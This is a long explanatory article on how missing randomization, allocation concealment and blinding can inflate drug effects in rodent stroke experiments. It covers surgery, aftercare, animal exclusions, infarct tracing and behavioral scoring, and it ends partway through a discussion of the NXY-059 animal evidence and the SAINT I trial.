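# Randomization and blinding in animal stroke studies, and how their absence affects reported drug effects

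## How a rodent stroke experiment works, and what randomization and blinding are

An ischemic stroke occurs when something, usually a clot, cuts off blood to part of the brain. Cells at the center of the affected region die within minutes. Cells in the surrounding zone, called the penumbra, stop working but stay alive for some hours. For decades researchers have looked for neuroprotectants, drugs that would keep those cells alive, and they usually test them on rats or mice in which a surgeon has caused a stroke. Trials on patients normally use randomization, which leaves it to chance who gets the drug, and blinding, which keeps those who treat and score the patients from knowing who got it. Many papers on animal stroke experiments reported neither.

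*1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) reviewed some 3,500 papers from 1957 to 2003 and listed 1,026 candidate treatments, from pit viper venom and aged garlic to cooling the body. Researchers had tested 912 of them only in animals, 97 in both animals and patients, and 17 only in patients. They had tested 603 in focal models, where the blood supply fails in one region of the brain. In those tests, 62% of the results favored the treatment, 34% showed no difference and 4% showed harm. A year later, *How can we improve the pre-clinical development of drugs for stroke?* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2007) counted at least 494 drugs with a reported benefit in animals, but only three treatments that convincingly helped patients: the clot-dissolving drug tPA (alteplase), aspirin, and care in a dedicated stroke unit. Neither drug is a neuroprotectant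 in the ordinary sense, since tPA reopens the artery and aspirin probably works by preventing an early second stroke.

Stroke care has improved a great deal since 2007, mostly through treatments that restore blood flow. Doctors now pull clots out through a catheter. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled data from five trials in which, for about every 2.6 patients treated this way, one ended up at least a grade less disabled. Tenecteplase has become the recommended alternative to alteplase, another clot-dissolving drug, according to *Very Early Short‐Course Cerebrolysin After Tenecteplase and Mechanical Thrombectomy*. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved asundexian to prevent further strokes, not to rescue tissue from the current one (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Factor XIa Inhibitor Asundexian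 for Secondary Stroke Prevention*).

Neuroprotection has advanced less. The 2026 guideline from the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association still does not recommend it as a routine category of treatment. But Gao and colleagues report that some drugs with several targets have helped patients in specific Chinese populations, and The News International's *New Chinese drug extends stroke treatment window from hours to 2 days* (2026) describes a trial in which the neuroprotectant loberamisal improved recovery when patients received it within 48 hours. It is not yet known whether these benefits hold elsewhere.

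For 51% of the 114 treatments that had reached patients, O'Collins and colleagues found that the first published use in people came before the first published test in a focal animal model. Quite a few of the clinical failures therefore had no earlier success in animals, which makes the old slogan that everything works in animals and nothing works in people a little too simple. In animals, the treatments that reached patients reduced damage by 31.3% on average, compared with 24.4% for the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

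Sena and colleagues give three possible explanations for the gap between animal and clinical results. The animal results may be falsely positive, the clinical trials may be falsely negative, or a rodent's stroke may be too unlike a human one. *The IMPROVE Guidelines* (Percie du Sert, Alfieri and colleagues, 2017) gives examples where the problem lay outside the animal laboratory. Gavestinel hardly enters the human brain. Tirilazad worked in animals that received it a median of ten minutes after the stroke began, but three-quarters of the patients in its trials waited more than three hours. Randomization and blinding bear on the first explanation, false positives in animals, which could arise from how researchers carry out the experiments.

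### From the cage to the stained brain

Most laboratories use young, healthy males, often from a single inbred strain. Percie du Sert and colleagues advise that the animals arrive at least seven days before surgery, because transport raises stress hormones and disturbs behavior for days. They also advise weighing the animals daily for at least three days, so that later weight loss is easy to notice, and keeping cage mates together throughout.

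The surgeon then blocks the middle cerebral artery, the most common site of ischemic stroke in people. They can clamp or tie the artery, burn it shut with an electric current, apply a chemical that makes it contract, or form a clot inside it. According to *A review of experimental models of focal cerebral ischemia* (Trotman-Lucas, Gibson and colleagues, 2021), the method used most often is to block the artery with a thread. In the mouse study *Intravenous immunoglobulin (IVIg) dampens neuronal toll-like receptor-mediated responses in ischemia*, for example, the researchers anesthetized male mice aged 12 to 14 weeks, opened the neck, cut one branch of the carotid artery and slid in a nylon filament with a blunted tip about 0.2 mm wide. They pushed it toward the brain until they felt light resistance, at the origin of the middle cerebral artery. After an hour they pulled the filament out and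 blood flowed again. In a sham group they exposed the same arteries but did nothing further to them.

Infarcts (areas of dead tissue) vary widely after the same operation, even within an inbred strain. In *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, van der Worp, Howells and colleagues explain why. Animals differ in the small side vessels that can carry blood around a blockage, the filament seals the artery better in some than in others, and blood pressure or oxygen may drop during surgery.

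In the mouse study, the researchers infused the drug, an antibody preparation, into a leg vein three hours after blood flow returned. The comparison animals received the vehicle, the carrier fluid without the drug. In other studies the first dose often comes much sooner, as it did with tirilazad.

During the operation and for hours afterwards, someone has to keep the animal warm and watch its breathing, and later make sure it eats and drinks. This care can alter the result. Cooling by itself shrinks infarcts, so a mouse that lies on a cold table for an hour has in effect received a treatment. The choice of anesthetic also matters, because ketamine blocks a receptor that many candidate stroke drugs were designed to block. Someone must also judge whether an animal is ill enough to be killed early.

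Researchers leave some animals out of the final analysis because they died, bled during surgery, or had an artery that the filament failed to block. A laboratory may track blood flow with a laser probe and exclude any animal whose flow did not fall far enough. Van der Worp and colleagues consider such exclusions legitimate when the researchers set the rules beforehand, the complication is unrelated to the treatment, and the person applying the rules does not know the animal's group.

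At the end of the experiment, often a day after the stroke, the experimenter kills the animal, removes the brain and cuts it into slices a millimeter or two thick. A common stain, TTC, turns red in living tissue, where working enzymes convert it to a pigment, and leaves dead tissue white. Someone photographs the slices, traces the white area on each and multiplies it by the slice's thickness. The sum over all slices is the infarct volume, the volume of brain tissue the stroke killed. Injured tissue swells, so many laboratories correct the figure by measuring the healthy tissue left on the damaged side and subtracting it from the volume of the opposite hemisphere. The person tracing has to judge where to draw the boundary when white shades into pink.

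Many researchers also record a neurobehavioral score, which rates how the animal moves or behaves. On one widely used scale, a rat gets 0 if it looks normal, 1 if it curls a forelimb when lifted by the tail, 2 if it also gives way to a sideways push, and 3 if it walks in circles as well. Scoring behavior this way depends more on the observer's judgment than measuring damage on a stained brain slice does. O'Collins and colleagues note that such scales for rats focus heavily on movement, and that animal researchers rely mainly on infarct volume while researchers running patient trials look mainly at function.

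### The safeguards and the biases they prevent

Suppose a laboratory operates on twenty mice over two days, ten to receive a drug and ten to receive the vehicle. If the surgeon does the vehicle mice on Monday, while still getting used to the filament, and the drug mice on Tuesday, the groups will differ before any mouse receives a dose. This systematic difference between the groups at the start is called selection bias. Randomization prevents it by assigning each animal through a chance procedure, such as a coin toss or a computer-generated list, so that every animal is equally likely to end up in either group. Taking mice from the cage "at random" is not randomization, because the experimenter tends to catch the slowest mice first. Neither is alternating between groups or assigning by odd and even numbers, since the experimenter can predict the next assignment and, perhaps without meaning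 to, save a promising animal for the drug.

Van der Worp and colleagues argue that even genetically near-identical mice need randomization, because most of the variation comes from causing the stroke. For that reason, they say, researchers should ideally randomize after the injury, when the surgeon can no longer influence which group gets a bad operation.

Allocation concealment means keeping the person who enrolls or operates on an animal from knowing its group. In clinical research, and in van der Worp and colleagues' usage, the term means only hiding the assignment list from the person who assigns subjects until the moment of assignment. Reviewers of stroke experiments usually use the broader sense. Macleod, Fisher and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practice*, define allocation as concealed when the investigator who causes, maintains and reverses the blockage, and who makes decisions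 about the animal's care, does not know the group. Some reviewers call this "blinded induction of ischemia", which is clearer. In practice, a colleague can prepare coded syringes from the randomization list and keep the key. Concealment in this broader sense helps prevent selection bias and performance bias, which is a systematic difference in how people handle the groups during the experiment. For example, they might leave one group on the warming pad longer or seat the filament slightly more firmly in the other.

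Blinded outcome assessment means that whoever measures the infarct or scores the behavior does not know which group the animal was in. It guards against detection bias, a systematic difference between groups in how people measure the outcome. Blinding the assessor is usually the easiest safeguard to arrange, since a colleague only has to relabel the slides. It can fail when the assessor can see which group an animal belongs to. Macleod and colleagues mention genetically modified mice whose coat color reveals their group, and ask authors to state when this happens.

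Attrition bias comes from animals dropping out of the experiment. If a harmful drug weakens mice so that those with the largest infarcts die first, and the researchers leave dead mice out of the analysis, the drug will look harmless or even helpful. To prevent this, researchers have to write the exclusion rules in advance, apply them blind and account for every animal they randomized.

Some researchers describe their animal experiments as "double-blind", a term from clinical trials in which neither patient nor doctor knows which treatment the patient receives. A mouse has no expectations about its injection, and van der Worp and colleagues question how well the researchers who use the term, and the journals that print it, understand blinding.

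### CAMARADES, its checklist and the STAIR criteria

To find out whether these safeguards matter, someone has to read hundreds of papers and record which safeguards each one reports. The group that has done most of this for stroke is CAMARADES, the Collaborative Approach to Meta Analysis and Review of Animal Data from Experimental Studies, which Malcolm Macleod and David Howells founded in 2004 and which later extended its reviews to other diseases, among them Alzheimer's. Its reviewers give a paper one point for each of ten study-quality items, the safeguards or design features that they check for:

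1. publication in a peer-reviewed journal
2. control of the animal's temperature
3. randomization
4. allocation concealment
5. blinded outcome assessment
6. avoidance of anesthetics that themselves protect or alter the brain
7. use of animals with high blood pressure or diabetes
8. a sample-size calculation
9. a statement of compliance with animal regulations
10. a statement about conflicts of interest

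Sena and colleagues explain that the list draws on older checklists, factors that mattered in clinical trials, and known hazards such as accidental cooling and ketamine. Every item counts the same, which makes the total hard to interpret. A paper can score seven out of ten without reporting randomization, concealment or blinding, yet van der Worp and colleagues point out that concealment may affect results far more than a sentence about regulations does. Reviewers can only credit what authors write down, so a low score may reflect a careless experiment or just a short methods section.

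The other standard is STAIR, the Stroke Therapy Academic Industry Roundtable, in which researchers from universities and drug companies recommend how to test a drug before it goes to patients. The first recommendations, from 1999, included dose-response curves, a defined time window for treatment, blinded and reproducible experiments, measures of both tissue and function, and tests in a species with a folded brain after the initial work in rodents. The *Update of the stroke therapy academic industry roundtable preclinical recommendations* (2009) added exclusion rules fixed in advance, sample-size calculations, and tests in females, in aged animals and in animals with conditions such as diabetes. While the CAMARADES items that bear on bias mostly concern how a single experiment is done, most of STAIR concerns the range of evidence for a drug, such as results from two or more laboratories,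 two or more species, both sexes, temporary and permanent blockage, and outcomes measured at four weeks.

O'Collins and colleagues scored every drug from 0 to 10 on a scale based on STAIR, but they deliberately left out randomization and blinding. A score of 10 meant that a drug had been tested in many kinds of experiment, which is easy to confuse with the experiments being rigorous. The person who measured the infarcts may still have known which animals had received the drug. Only a few of the treatments already used in patients scored 10, including NXY-059, which later failed in a large trial.

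### Two ways to state an effect

Reviewers who want to pool experiments must put the results on a common scale, since a rat's infarct is many times the size of a mouse's. Suppose untreated animals average 200 mm³ of dead tissue and treated animals 130 mm³, and the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual animals around their group's average, is 60 mm³ in both groups. The normalized mean difference (NMD) states the treatment effect as a percentage of the damage in untreated animals:

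NMD = (200 − 130) / 200 = 35%

The standardized mean difference (SMD) divides the same gap by the standard deviation:

SMD = (200 − 130) / 60 ≈ 1.17

O'Collins and colleagues calculated their averages of 31.3% and 24.4% with the NMD formula, which they called "level of protection". If healthy animals do not score zero on a measure, reviewers first subtract the score of sham-operated animals, so that 100% always means complete protection.

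Reviewers of small animal studies often prefer the normalized mean difference (NMD) to the standardized mean difference (SMD), mainly because a handful of animals gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With six animals in each group, the estimate is typically off by about a fifth. If the drug saves 70 mm³ of tissue, a laboratory that observes a standard deviation of 47 mm³ would report an SMD of about 1.5, and one that observes 73 mm³ would report about 0.96, while the NMD would be 35% in both. More consistent surgery also raises the SMD. With a true standard deviation of 30 mm³, the same drug would give an SMD of 2.3. The SMD is also hard to interpret. *A combined pre-clinical meta-analysis and randomized confirmatory trial approach* includes an SMD of −0.66 for infarct size in mice that lack a gene called NOX2, but readers can't tell from that number alone whether the mice lost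 a tenth less tissue or a third less.

The NMD only works on scales with a meaningful zero, so reviewers use the SMD instead for some behavioral scores. The NMD is also lopsided, because protection cannot exceed 100% but harm has no limit. O'Collins and colleagues had to leave out one hamster study that showed 1,250% more damage with tPA.

Randomization and blinding do not protect a small experiment from chance. With ten animals in each group, the example's 35% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 61%. Macleod and colleagues estimate that most experimental stroke studies have a one-in-three chance of detecting a 20% difference in outcome, which is close to what the example's numbers would give. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by averaging many experiments and giving the more precise ones more weight. In *Pooling of Animal Experimental Data Reveals Influence of Study Design*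 (2004), Macleod, O'Collins and colleagues did this early on for nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, and estimated an improvement of about 29%. Averaging does not correct an error that all the experiments share, and it cannot include unpublished results. Percie du Sert and colleagues cite an estimate that missing results alone inflate the average effect in animal stroke studies by around 30%.

To look for bias, reviewers split the experiments by a study-quality item, such as randomization, and compare the average effects of the two groups. They may report the difference in percentage points or as a percentage of one group's average effect. Sena and colleagues wrote in 2007 that non-randomized studies of cooling overstated the reduction in infarct volume by 27%, while *Systematic reviews and meta-analysis of preclinical studies* (Sena, Currie and colleagues, 2014) gives the gap for the same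 treatment as 10%. The two figures agree if randomized studies averaged about 37% protection and non-randomized ones about 47%, because the difference of 10 percentage points is 27% of 37.

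## How knowing an animal's group can change surgery, care and scoring

A gap of ten percentage points between randomized and non-randomized experiments can arise without anyone cheating. Many steps in a stroke experiment involve small decisions, and someone who knows which animals are getting the drug and hopes it works could carry out each step slightly differently for the two groups. This biases the result only if the step affects the outcome and the person actually carries it out differently when they know the group. Researchers have measured how several of the steps affect the outcome, but much less often whether knowing the group changes what people do.

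Small differences between the groups are hard to notice because infarct size varies so much. Ström, Ingberg and colleagues (2013), in *Method parameters’ impact on mortality and variability in rat stroke experiments*, collected 502 control groups of rats, with nine animals per group on average. The standard deviation of infarct size averaged 28.9% of the mean. Ingberg, Dock and colleagues (2016), in *Method parameters’ impact on mortality and variability in mouse stroke experiments*, later found almost the same figure, 29.5%, in 500 control groups of mice. Two groups of nine rats that received identical treatment would typically differ by about 11% by chance, so an experimenter who biased the result by 10% would see nothing odd in the data.

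Both meta-analyses compared methods by how much the infarcts varied and how many animals died, but not by whether the infarcts got larger or smaller. A method that makes infarcts more variable does not favor the drug if both groups get it, but it means that biased choices can affect the result more.

### Choosing the animals and the order of surgery

Born (2024) suggests in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* that the slow mice an experimenter tends to catch first may also be less healthy or less afraid of the experimenter's hand, but gives no measurements to support this.

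It is unclear how much steering particular mice into one group matters for stroke, since one of the main differences between mice is invisible from outside. Yoshimura, Dorok and colleagues (2024) report in *Reliable infarction of the middle cerebral artery territory in C57BL/6 mice* that about half the mice of the most common laboratory strain lack a short segment of artery that would otherwise supply the back of the brain during the operation. Those mice can suffer an additional infarct there, but nobody could pick them out by eye. Thin or sluggish mice would be easy to pick out, though, and a researcher who believes in a drug may feel, without quite admitting it, that giving it to a sickly mouse would waste a dose.

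The order in which animals are operated on matters if the surgery changes over the day or over months. *A Comparative Study of Variables Influencing Ischemic Injury* (Morris, Wright and colleagues, 2016) describes the filament method as simple in theory but hard to master, and harder in mice than in rats. The practice effect that made Monday's mice differ from Tuesday's in the earlier example could therefore continue for months.

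The evidence on how much the surgeon matters is mixed. Knab, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Stroke Outcome in Mice*, went back over brain scans of 291 mice of one strain and found that infarct volume did not depend on who had operated. Infarct volume did depend on the surgeon in a more varied cohort with several genotypes and two surgeons. Both results compare surgeons, so they are weak evidence about how knowing the groups affects a single surgeon's work. They are still a reason not to have one person operate on all the animals in the drug group and a colleague on all the others.

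Time of day could matter too. Rats and mice are active at night, and their body temperature and hormone levels follow a daily cycle, so a stroke in the morning may differ from one in the evening. Morris and colleagues operated only while the lights were on, but that still left a twelve-hour window. Someone who knows the groups could unintentionally operate on the drug animals first, while fresh, and the vehicle animals at the end of the day. This is plausible reasoning rather than a finding.

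Randomizing in blocks keeps the groups balanced over time, whereas tossing a coin for each of twenty mice gives ten in each group less than 18% of the time. Born describes blocks of four animals, two given the drug and two the vehicle, in random order. But a surgeon who can see the assignments can predict some of the later ones. Once the first two mice in a block have received the drug, the next two must get the vehicle, so the surgeon can save a healthy-looking mouse for the following block, where it might get the drug.

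### Causing the stroke

Infarct size depends heavily on how long the blockage lasts. Among the 291 mice, Knab and colleagues found a mean infarct of 14.6 mm³ after 30 minutes of blockage, 31.9 mm³ after 45 minutes and 50.2 mm³ after 60 minutes, or about 1.2 mm³ more for each extra minute. Suppose a surgeon removes the filament from every drug mouse at 45 minutes but, less anxious about the vehicle mice, removes theirs five minutes late. The vehicle infarcts would average about 38 mm³ and the drug infarcts about 32 mm³, so an inert drug would appear to reduce the damage by 16%. Even a one-minute delay would produce an apparent benefit of nearly 4%.

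Placing the filament leaves more room for judgment than timing does. In the procedure that Morris and colleagues used, the surgeon monitors blood flow with a laser probe, waits for a sudden drop, and then pushes the filament half a millimeter further. A surgeon who knows each animal's group might accept a mediocre drop in a mouse from the drug group but reposition the filament after a similar drop in a vehicle mouse, and consider the repositioning good technique.

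Yoshimura and colleagues showed how sensitive the infarct is to such details. They tied off the same small side artery in two groups of ten mice and varied the length of the filament's silicone tip. On a measure corrected for swelling, the infarct averaged 44.3% with a 4 mm tip and 26.1% with a 1.5 mm tip. The long tip caused infarcts in the neighboring artery's territory in six of the ten mice, and the short tip in none. In another group they left the side artery open, and blood flow fell much less. When they pinched that artery with forceps, the flow dropped to the level that causes a stroke. In *Surgery-Related Thrombosis Critically Affects the Brain Infarct Volume in Mice*, Lin, Miao and colleagues (2013) report that clots caused by the surgery can also change the size of the infarct.

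These methods probably differ more than a surgeon's technique would vary by accident within one method. But small variations in technique may help explain why laboratories get such different results. Morris and colleagues cite groups that used similar protocols in mice, all with a 30-minute blockage, but got mean infarcts ranging from 11.1% to 55.6% of the cortex on the affected side.

There is good evidence that surgical details change the infarct. Surgeons may alter those details when they know an animal's group. This is an inference, but it gets some support from the larger drug effects that reviewers often find in studies without blinded surgery. Yoshimura and colleagues could not blind their surgeon because they were comparing surgical methods, but they randomized the mice and blinded the analysis. Researchers testing a drug do not usually face this obstacle.

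Anesthesia and body temperature need adjusting throughout a procedure. *A robust and reproducible automated MRI pipeline for quantifying tissue outcomes* (Lynch, Cabeen and colleagues, 2026) describes brain scans in the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), a trial in six American laboratories. Operators adjusted the anesthetic to keep each animal breathing normally, but did not record the breathing rates as data. An operator who knew which group each animal was in could adjust the anesthetic more attentively for one group, and the records would not show it.

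Knowing an animal's group could also affect how warm the experimenter keeps it. Morris and colleagues kept their mice between 36 and 38 °C during surgery. Two groups could stay within that range and still differ by a degree or more, and cooling by itself shrinks infarcts. In Ström and colleagues' rat meta-analysis, infarct size varied less where researchers used a heating system that responds to the animal's temperature. The standard deviation, as a percentage of the mean, was 6.9 points lower. Mortality was 9.1 percentage points higher among rats that woke up during the blockage. Ström and colleagues draw no conclusions from these two results because they had not set out to test them. Both results also concern methods that a laboratory applies to all its animals, so they don't show whether unblinded experimenters keep one group warmer than the other.

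### Aftercare

After surgery, Morris and colleagues gave each mouse an injection of saline, put half of its cage on a heating pad, and supplied recovery gel and softened food. An experimenter could easily give more of this care to animals they expect to recover, check on them more often, or wait longer before deciding that a sick one must be killed.

These decisions can affect which animals reach the final analysis. In control groups with reported mortality, an average of 15.1% of rats and 14% of mice died. Being more patient with the drug-treated mice would improve the drug's survival figures but also keep more large infarcts in that group's average, so the direction of the bias is not obvious. Ingberg and colleagues have addressed this in their own laboratory by ranking every death as the worst possible outcome, so that a dead animal still counts against its group. Without such a method,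 readers at least need to know how many animals died, but Ingberg and colleagues had this number for only 80 of their 500 control groups.

Some evidence that expectations change how animals perform comes from psychology. In the early 1960s, Born recounts, Robert Rosenthal and colleagues gave students ordinary rats from a single colony to train. They told some students that their rats had been bred to learn well, and others that theirs had been bred to learn badly. The supposedly bright rats did better in all five classes. No class's result was significant by itself, but the pooled difference was (p = 0.02). The students may have handled the "bright" rats more gently, trained them more patiently or scored them more generously, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Teaching a rat to press a lever is also very different from nursing a mouse after a stroke. But a researcher testing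 a new drug usually has a reason to want certain animals to do better, while the students had no particular reason to want their rats to succeed or fail.

### Leaving an animal out

Suppose a drug is inert, and the drug and vehicle groups each have ten mice with infarcts of 100, 120, 140 and so on up to 280 mm³, for a mean of 190 mm³. The experimenter notices the two mice in the drug group with infarcts of 260 and 280 mm³, remembers that one bled during surgery and the other was slow to wake up, and excludes both. The remaining eight average 170 mm³. The vehicle group still averages 190 mm³, because nobody looked for a reason to exclude the two mice with the largest infarcts. The drug now appears to reduce infarct volume by 20/190, or 10.5%.

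If the experimenter also excludes the two animals with the smallest infarcts from the vehicle group, suspecting that the filament never sealed the artery, the vehicle mean rises to 210 mm³ and the apparent benefit becomes 19%. Each exclusion would seem fair if the experimenter had applied the same rule to both groups.

Neither result would be statistically significant with groups this small, but a meta-analysis would still add them to the drug's average benefit. In *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?*, Holman, Piper and colleagues (2016) simulated how often missing animals lead to a statistically significant result. They generated 10,000 experiments with eight animals per group and no real effect. With every animal included, about 5% of the experiments were significant, as expected. Deleting three animals at random did not change that rate, but deleting the three that most weakened the expected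 effect raised it to 23%. In simulated samples that contained outliers, the rate rose from 4.7% to 46% in the worst case, where they dropped a low outlier from one group and a high one from the other. Starting with larger groups helped when they still removed only three animals, but it did not prevent an inflated effect size when they removed 20% of the animals.

The simulation assumes someone who always picks the most inconvenient animals. A real experimenter would do this less efficiently, especially if they had to decide before seeing the infarcts. Holman and colleagues also looked for signs of this problem in published work, including 316 experiments that measured infarct volume. In more than half, readers could not tell whether any animals had been lost. In 38 experiments, the numbers in the methods and results differed, and the authors fully explained the loss in only 13 of these.

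Papers that accounted poorly for their animals did not report the largest effects, as might be expected if biased exclusion were inflating the published results. The median effect was 1.42 standard deviations where the animal numbers matched, 1.19 where they were unclear and 1.10 where animals had gone missing, and differences of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.259). This is a weak test, since matching numbers may hide animals that researchers dropped before counting began. Exclusion can clearly distort a result, but the published papers are not enough to estimate how much it has distorted stroke research.

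Fixing the exclusion rules in advance helps, but researchers disagree about what the rules should be. Many laboratories exclude animals whose blood flow fell by less than 70%. Morris and colleagues found no statistical support for this cutoff in their mice and recommend using the laser probe mainly to guide the filament and to spot bleeding or an early return of blood flow. But in the rat meta-analysis, infarcts varied less in experiments that excluded animals without a drop in blood flow. With no agreed rule, an unblinded experimenter can find a respectable argument for either excluding or keeping an animal.

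### Tracing the dead tissue

Different people outline the same infarct differently. Before the SPAN trial began, its researchers stained the brains of 36 mice and took 746 photographs of the slices. Six people, one from each laboratory, outlined the tissue on a website that hid the identity of the images, with at least two people outlining each image. Their results typically varied by 2.5% of the mean for the whole brain and 18.5% for the infarct. Lynch and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to slices that were torn, distorted or badly stained. In 25 cases the raters differed by less than 5%.

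Friedlaender, Bohmann and colleagues (2017) likewise report in *Reliability of infarct volumetry* that freehand tracing of stained slices is unreliable, both between raters and when one rater repeats the measurement. Raters may agree better on a coarser judgment. *Rapid Assessment of Stroke Severity* describes a quick visual score for unstained rat brains. Three raters using it reached an agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

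A high correlation can overstate how well two raters agree. It can be high when they agree on which infarcts are large and which are small, even if they disagree about the sizes. In another check for SPAN, two experts outlined the infarcts on ten brain scans. Their volumes had a correlation of 0.969 but typically differed by 2.22 mm³, about 19% of the average infarct volume of 11.56 mm³.

If the raters do not know the groups, disagreement like this only adds noise, but it shows how much an unblinded rater could bias the measurements. On a round patch of dead tissue 4 mm across, drawing the edge 0.1 mm further in removes nearly 10% of the area, and the line would still look correct.

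Infarct volume is nevertheless less open to biased scoring than many outcomes. A rater's bias can only affect the tracing within the blurred zone at the infarct's edge, so it can't make a large infarct look small. Someone who doesn't know the groups can also retrace the saved photographs. Software such as SPAN can do the tracing too, applying the same thresholds to every scan. SPAN's volumes matched the two experts' about as closely as the experts' matched each other.

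Blinding the person who measures the infarct cannot make up for an unblinded surgeon. If the surgeon leaves the filament in the vehicle mice for five extra minutes, those mice really do have larger infarcts. A blinded rater would measure the difference accurately, and a second rater would confirm it.

### Rating behavior

The behavior a rater scores lasts a few seconds, and nobody can check the score unless someone films it. In a study by Morris and colleagues, a rater who did not know the groups scored mice on a six-point scale. A mouse scores 1 if it curls to one side in fewer than half of its attempts when the rater lifts it by the tail, 2 if it does so in more than half, and 3 if it curls strongly at once and holds the position for more than a second or two. A rater who knew the groups and hoped the drug worked could lift a treated mouse once more after a bad attempt, or judge that it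 held the curl only briefly. If the treated group would otherwise average 2.5, and the rater scores two borderline mice out of ten one point too low, the average falls to 2.3, an apparent improvement of 8%.

Tests that count something depend less on the rater's judgment. In the staircase test that Knab and colleagues used, mice reach for food pellets with each paw, and the score is the percentage they collect. Knab and colleagues also blinded the testers to the treatment.

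A rater who always favored the drug group would score just as consistently as an unbiased one, so high agreement between a rater's repeated scores does not rule out bias. *The Foot Fault Scoring System to Assess Skilled Walking in Rodents* tested how well two raters agreed with their own earlier scores when they scored the same rats' walking again. Agreement on the combined total score was high, at 0.969 for one rater and 0.950 for the other, although it fell to 0.652 for one rater on one type of paw placement.

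Observers have given the same animals different behavioral scores when they believed the animals came from different groups. This is direct evidence that belief about the group changes the score, so bias in scoring is better demonstrated than bias in surgery or aftercare.

### When the drug gives the group away

A coded syringe may hide the group only until the drug starts to act. Drugs that block the same receptor as ketamine can make a rat stagger or weave its head from side to side. Other drugs make the animal drowsy or cause a drop in blood pressure that shows on the monitor. Methylene blue, a dye tested as a stroke treatment, colors the urine. A clot-dissolving drug can cause bleeding visible on brain slices, so even someone who has never seen the animals may guess the group.

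If a drug has a visible side effect, such as staggering, an experimenter can tell which animals received it. When a laboratory labels every drug syringe "A" and every vehicle syringe "B", seeing the side effect in one rat reveals the group of every animal in the experiment. Giving each animal its own code means that only that rat's group is revealed.

In the mouse experiment with the antibody preparation, the researchers gave the drug three hours after blood flow had returned, so its visible effects could not have influenced how the surgeon caused the stroke. They could still have influenced aftercare, exclusions and behavioral scoring, which came later. The drug may also change the behavioral score directly. A drowsy mouse that hardly moves will not walk in circles, and on some scales it may look less impaired than it is.

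It is hard to say how often visible drug effects have unblinded stroke experiments, but a laboratory can check its own by asking the person scoring the animals to guess each one's group. With twenty animals, someone guessing at random will get fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time. Many correct guesses do not prove bias, because if the drug works, the rater can guess correctly from how well the animals are doing. It is better to ask soon after the dose, before any recovery can offer a clue, and to ask what each guess was based on.

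## NXY-059: the animal evidence, the failed trial and the reanalysis by study quality

NXY-059 had one of the stronger-looking animal records among stroke drugs that reached patients, and its clinical trials were among the largest. After the drug failed, reviewers returned to the animal papers and compared results according to the safeguards each paper reported. The drug looked much weaker in papers that reported randomization or concealment, as one would expect if people who knew the groups had favored the treated animals. But the comparison rests on nine papers, which also differ in many other ways.

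### A laboratory reagent becomes a drug

NXY-059 is a spin trap, a compound that binds free radicals to form a more stable compound. Free radicals are highly reactive molecules that form in large numbers when blood returns to tissue that has been starved of it. Chemists originally used spin traps to measure free radicals. In the Japanese review *神経保護療法・神経再生療法の今後* (roughly, "The future of neuroprotective and neuroregenerative therapy"), Kuroda recalls arriving in 1995 at Bo Siesjö's laboratory in Lund, Sweden, which had spent several years testing an older spin trap called PBN. PBN had given some good results, but it dissolved readily in fat and was too toxic for patients. That year the laboratory received a proposal to help develop NXY-059.

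Siesjö planned the rat experiments with patients in mind. Most laboratories at the time gave a drug before the stroke or immediately afterwards, often by injection into the abdomen. The Lund group blocked the artery for two hours, waited one to six hours after blood flow returned, and then infused the drug into a vein for 24 to 48 hours while the rats moved freely. Kuroda reports that the drug significantly reduced infarct size and still worked at later times than earlier candidates had.

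Other laboratories then tested NXY-059 in rats with temporary or permanent blockages, rabbits with clots, and marmosets (small monkeys) with strokes. In *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, Macleod and colleagues (2008) found eleven papers reporting such experiments and judged that together they met every STAIR criterion.

The studies met the criteria as a group, with different papers meeting different ones. The primate evidence came from the marmoset papers, and the evidence on temporary blockage came from rats. One of the nine criteria Macleod and colleagues applied was that experiments be blinded and randomized, which a literature can satisfy through a few papers even if the rest do not. Only one publication reported meeting all the STAIR criteria that concern the quality of an experiment. The Lund study was clinically realistic but scored 3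 out of 10 on the CAMARADES checklist. Two of those points were for peer review and a suitable anesthetic, so it can have reported at most one of randomization, concealment and blinded outcome assessment.

### SAINT I and SAINT II

The drug company AstraZeneca sponsored two trials under the name SAINT (Stroke-Acute Ischemic NXY Treatment). In both, a computer-generated code assigned patients to a 72-hour infusion of NXY-059 or placebo, which had to begin within six hours of the first symptoms. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had received the drug.

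The primary outcome was disability after 90 days, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (bedridden and in need of constant care). Patients who died also counted as 5. The secondary outcomes included the NIHSS, a neurological examination scored from 0 to 42, and the Barthel index, which rates how independently someone manages daily activities such as dressing and walking.

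SAINT I enrolled 1,722 patients. Its main report, *NXY-059 for acute ischemic stroke* (2006), gives an odds ratio of 1.20 in favor of the drug (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.42, P = 0.038). This means that the odds of scoring on the better side of any cutoff on the Rankin scale were about 20% higher with NXY-059. The drug did not significantly improve the NIHSS score or the Barthel index. In an unplanned analysis of patients who received alteplase, those given NXY-059 had fewer brain hemorrhages.

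Lees, Davalos and colleagues (2006), in *Additional Outcomes and Subgroup Analyses of NXY-059 for Acute Ischemic Stroke*, tried to explain why one scale had improved and the others had not. The planned NIHSS test assumed that changes in score would follow a bell curve. Because the investigators gave every patient who died a score of 42, the distribution of changes had two peaks, and the test had little chance of detecting a benefit. The drug also seemed to help more in the first weeks. At seven days the neurological scores, the Barthel index and the Rankin scale all favored it.

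These arguments are reasonable, but they came after the fact, and the main result was not strong. An inert drug would produce a difference at least as large as SAINT I's in about one trial in 26. Lees and colleagues call SAINT I the first trial of a neuroprotectant in acute stroke to succeed on its primary outcome, and one success at this level after a long run of failures is weak evidence. They also say that the probability of a false positive "remains 0.038", but a P value does not give that probability, which also depends on how likely the drug was to work beforehand. In 2006, a neuroprotectant was not very likely to work.

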